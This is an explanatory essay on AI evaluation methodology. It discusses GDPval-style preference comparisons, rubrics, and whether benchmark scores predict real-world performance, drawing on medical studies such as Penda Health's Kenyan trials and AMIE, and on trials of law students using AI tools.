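The researchers also used a model grader, Llama 4 Maverick, to compare more systems. Its choices had matched those of the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor's did. In its ranking, Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every AI model ranked above the average professor.

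### GDPval's comparisons with professionals' work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 44 occupations, including law. OpenAI created this benchmark with professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience and based its 1,320 tasks on their real work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and professionals. A comparison took over an hour on average, compared with about two minutes in *JudgmentBench*.

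Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at publication, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with the professionals' work. OpenAI later reported about 74% for the best model in updated results.

This measure counts ties in the model's favour, so a model can score 50% while losing more comparisons than it wins. For example, a model that wins 35% of comparisons, ties 15% and loses 50% would score 50%, but the professionals would score 65% by the same rule. If each tie counted as half a win, a score of 50% would mean equality.

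Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the same 220 public tasks. It gives models web access and the ability to run commands on a computer, then turns blind comparisons into Elo ratings, a version of Bradley–Terry strengths. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means one side is ten times as likely to win as to lose. Artificial Analysis currently lists Claude Opus 5.5 first (1866 points), followed by Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). The nine-point lead means Claude would beat Muse only about 51% of the time, so the order at the top matters little. The ratings also don't show how often any of these models would beat a professional.

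Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are precisely specified and allow no conversation, whereas professionals often have to work out what the task is. When the researchers gave a model less context, it did worse. A high win rate therefore shows that a model can produce good work once someone has defined the job.

### What a preference hides

If graders only pick the better of two pieces of work, researchers can't tell why they preferred it, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked graders to justify their choices. GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions. A law firm could fix poor formatting with a template, but a model that doesn't follow instructions would need much closer supervision. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its layout and accuracy more carefully, its win rate rose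 by five percentage points.

A grader may also miss an error. Suppose a lawyer compares the exam-style letter about the non-compete clause with one that also falsely states that the supply contract is still in force. Unless she opens the contract, she may prefer the second letter because it seems more thorough. A rubric that mentions the contract would prompt her to check. *JudgmentBench* included some tasks with documents of more than 100 pages and told lawyers they could skim them. The lawyers could judge how well an answer read, but often had little chance of noticing what it left out.

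Preferences can also make a difference in taste look like a difference in quality. Suppose one letter tells the owner to call her customer today, another tells her to look for an email first, and six of ten lawyers prefer the first. All ten may see little difference between the letters, or they may be firmly split over the risk of calling. Asking the same lawyers about several similar cases would help show which is true. A forced choice makes this harder to tell, because lawyers who think the letters are equally good must still pick one.

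### Combining comparisons with rubrics

The simplest combination is to give graders a rubric as a guide and let them make the final choice. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) did something like this to label 1,331 pairs of legal answers. In a double-blind check of only about 67 pairs (5%), human reviewers agreed with each other about 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the experts in GDPval, but these pairs may have been easier to judge. Using a rubric as a guide can also bring back its blind spots. If the rubric doesn't mention the renewal notice, a grader may treat a paragraph about the notice as a distraction.

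Researchers can also derive criteria from experts' choices. Yang said that the *JudgmentBench* team was working on ways to generate rubrics that reproduce lawyers' preferences. Such a rubric might reveal standards that lawyers apply but can't state. It might also score answers higher just for being longer, so the researchers would first need comparisons between answers of similar length. Lawyers could then review the criteria and reject any that they wouldn't defend to a client.

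A third option is to ask experts which answer they prefer and have them check separately for serious errors. The law professors' study came close, since a judge could prefer an answer and still flag it as harmful. For legal work, graders should have to consult the documents during this check. A firm choosing between two models could then see which one its lawyers prefer and how often each makes a mistake that would hurt a client.

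## Whether test scores predict performance in practice

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts later performance, such as how well a licensing exam forecasts the care doctors give five years later. Testers usually express it as a correlation. To calculate that correlation for an AI benchmark, researchers would need results from many models in real use, but field trials usually test just one. Such a trial can show whether that model helped, but not whether a higher-scoring model would have helped more.

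### The trouble with outcomes

Outcomes can be a poor measure of advice because they also depend on other things. The engineering firm's biggest customer might have renewed its contract anyway, and then a lawyer who missed the notice would look as good as the one who found it. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a brief's persuasiveness may depend on the judge and the other side. If good briefs won 60% of similar cases and mediocre ones won 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

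In primary care, many patients recover with or without the right treatment. If a doctor mistakes a cold for flu, the patient will usually be fine, so a wrong diagnosis may not affect the outcome.

### Members of the public using a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared models' test scores with what happened when people used the same models. They registered their design before recruiting 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home,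 mostly search engines and health websites. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later had GPT-4o simulate the participants.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Control group | significantly more often than people using the models | about as often as people using the models |

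Information was lost in both directions between the people and the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out part of what the model needed, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their scores when given the whole scenario.

People then did little better than if they had chosen from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The conditions the models mentioned were correct 34.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the conditions in people's final answers.

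The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so a model that listed five possibilities had five chances, while participants listed 1.33 on average. The gap was much smaller for the choice of care, which doesn't have this flaw, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with a frightening headache might describe it more fully. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better.

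### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

Bean and colleagues' study covered three models and ten scenarios, so they could test directly whether exam scores predict performance in practice. They picked 236 licensing-exam questions on the same conditions as the scenarios and compared each model's score on a topic with how well people using that model did on the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario.

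Simulated users were only slightly better predictors. For the choice of care, the slope of the line relating simulated to human results was 0.33 for GPT-4o and 0.31 and 0.20 for the other two models. With a slope of 0.33, if simulated users did 30 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real users would be expected to do only about 10 points better. For naming medical conditions, all three slopes were close to zero or negative.

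With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise and could have missed a moderate relationship. The simulated users also varied less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did. Real people given the same scenario left out different details and drew different conclusions.

The simulation used one model with one short set of instructions, so a more elaborate version might do better. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with benchmarks such as *DLawBench* and *SWE-CLAR*, whose clients are also AI models.

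### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice that the clinician may ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

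Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits in early 2025, after Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians the tool. Outside physicians rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had it. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

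The reported figures imply that treatment errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to 49%. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, 4.3% of those in the control group and 3.8% of those in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. If the raters were right, about half of all visits involved a treatment error, yet more than 95% of the patients who answered felt better, so outcomes like these can barely distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

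The ratings have weaknesses too. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.22 and 0.29. The physicians also saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to record more, so some of the improvement may be in note-keeping, especially the 32% fall in history-taking errors. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a 21.5% fall in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

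The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance, and clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the control group, and the reduction in treatment errors tripled. The model was the same throughout, so its benchmark scores couldn't have predicted the improvement.

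*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial at Penda that measured outcomes more carefully. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's.

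Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits did find that the odds of a clinician recording an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures.

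Even that trial could miss important successes. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but the tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Exams rarely test this kind of issue-spotting. If she had sent the boy home, his cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days and the visit would have counted as a success.

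### AMIE with real patients

After tests with patient actors, Google's AMIE was tried with real patients in a small study at a Boston primary care clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 adults chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient was at risk. The physicians never had to stop a conversation, but in three cases they clarified or corrected something, such as when the patient should seek emergency care.

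Eight weeks later, reviewers read the patients' records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked it first in 56% of 98 cases and among its top three in 75%. In the later study with actors, the text version of AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90% of cases. The systems and cases differed, so the comparison is rough. One difference is that a scripted patient has one definite illness, whereas no test had confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the real cases.

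Evaluators found AMIE's plans about as appropriate and safe as the physicians', but rated the physicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. They also rated the two sides' lists of possible diagnoses as similar. The lists weren't entirely independent, because the clinic sent AMIE's list to the physicians before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys that physicians returned, they reported that they hadn't had the chance to read it.

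The study provides little evidence about escalation because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. It also excluded the patients who would have been most useful for testing unstated goals. Two people turned out to want to discuss something other than their stated reason for visiting, but one concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, both of which the study ruled out.

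The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved patients' care. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a larger study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, that will compare AI with standard practice. Google has since launched that study.

### Real questions with opposite results

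An easier way to bring tests closer to practice is to use questions that clinicians have asked. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, a team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At first the team used only exam questions and HealthBench, and AI models judged the answers. According to JMIR, the team added 100 real questions after peer reviewers criticised this approach. Three physicians from a group of 12 judged each answer without knowing which tool had written it.

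TechTarget reports that the general-purpose models beat the specialised tools on all three tests. On exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%. The exam predicted which type of tool physicians would prefer, but a comparison of five tools is weak evidence that exam scores predict performance in practice.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar but larger comparison in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions physicians had sent to OpenEvidence, and 149 practising physicians compared its answers with those of three newer general-purpose models. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models* describes the two studies' conclusions as opposite.

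The source of the questions may be part of the reason. The NYU questions came from physicians using a general-purpose model. People learn what a tool is good at and choose their questions accordingly, so these questions, though real, may not be representative. Neither study's ratings show what the physician who asked a question then did for the patient.

### When the advice is wrong

In the Kenyan trial, clinicians often made too little use of good advice. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They approved of 180 of the clinicians' 195 decisions to follow an alert fully, 86 of the 573 decisions to follow one in part, and 18 of the 232 decisions to ignore one.

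Physicians can also trust bad advice too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested this in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

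The newsletter AI-Rx reports that physicians who might receive wrong advice on three of six cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the first group scored about 23 percentage points lower on the other three. Neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the advice prevented the lower scores.

The trial doesn't show that AI makes physicians worse overall, because every participant had access to it. The AI's advice was also wrong half the time, far more often than Penda's alerts. If 4% of a tool's advice were wrong and each error lowered performance by 23 points, the average loss would be about one point, which the good advice might easily outweigh.

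The finding matters most for escalation, where the person who takes over is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. Suppose a model hands over 100 cases with a suggested diagnosis, and ten of the suggestions are wrong. A physician who works through every case alone might catch eight of the errors. If she accepts half the suggestions without checking, she will catch about four, and six will reach patients instead of two.

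Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A hospital might reduce this deference by having physicians record a diagnosis before they see the model's, though this would take some extra time.

### Law students using AI

Randomised trials in law have mostly used students and invented assignments. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had law students do tasks such as drafting a complaint, with or without GPT-4. In blind grading, GPT-4 improved the quality of the work only slightly and inconsistently, but students worked much faster with it. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained most. The students were also largely right when asked which tasks GPT-4 had helped with most. Knowing when a tool is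 useful is a small part of professional judgment, and few tests measure it.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and other colleagues had students use two newer AI tools on six tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview deepened the students' analysis but also introduced some invented legal material. Students using Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before answering, submitted about as little invented material as students working without AI. Both tools improved the overall quality of the work.

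These trials measured more than speed and accuracy, but the assignments told students what to produce. The students could not question a client or learn later that the client had wanted something else. Guha and colleagues write that, apart from a handful of studies, little is known about how legal professionals use AI in practice.

### Who could run better legal tests

Guha and colleagues argue that this lack of evidence has institutional causes. Whoever runs a benchmark chooses the tasks, the sample of cases, the testing procedure, the measures, which systems to test and how much to publish. Each choice can change the result, and each type of organisation has reasons to choose badly or lacks something it needs to choose well.

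| Who might run the tests | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell legal AI | Money and technical skill | They gain from tests that flatter their products |
| Law firms and other buyers | They know how lawyers use the tools | Good information gives them an edge over rivals, so they keep it |
| Academics | Independence and careful methods | They have little money and little access to the tools or to client files |
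| Courts, bar associations and government agencies | A duty to the public | They lack technical expertise |

An academic study found that a legal research tool from Thomson Reuters made things up in 33% of queries. The company replied that its own tests had found an error rate of about 10%, but it didn't publish its questions, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to what lawyers experience. Another company, Paxton AI, advertised a score of over 94% on a Stanford benchmark. The task was to recognise whether one case had explicitly overruled another, which very simple software can do almost perfectly.

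Legal test scores are also a poor guide to performance in other places or later years, because the right answer to a question about eviction can differ between counties and change from year to year. Whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia doesn't depend on where the patient lives. A full test of a tool that advises tenants would need questions for every county and regular updates.

Harvey has published more than a thousand realistic legal tasks since Guha and colleagues wrote that no public benchmarks exist for drafting briefs or marking up contracts, so that part of their argument is out of date.

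They don't recommend a single solution. With enough money, a government agency could test legal tools the way NIST, the US standards agency, tests face recognition. With less, an industry consortium or a grant-funded research project could do some of this testing. A consortium of law firms may be best placed to study predictive validity, because its members can see both the tools and the real work. The firms could record how much partners had to correct each tool's drafts, then check whether the benchmark ranked the tools in the same order, all without waiting for cases to be decided.
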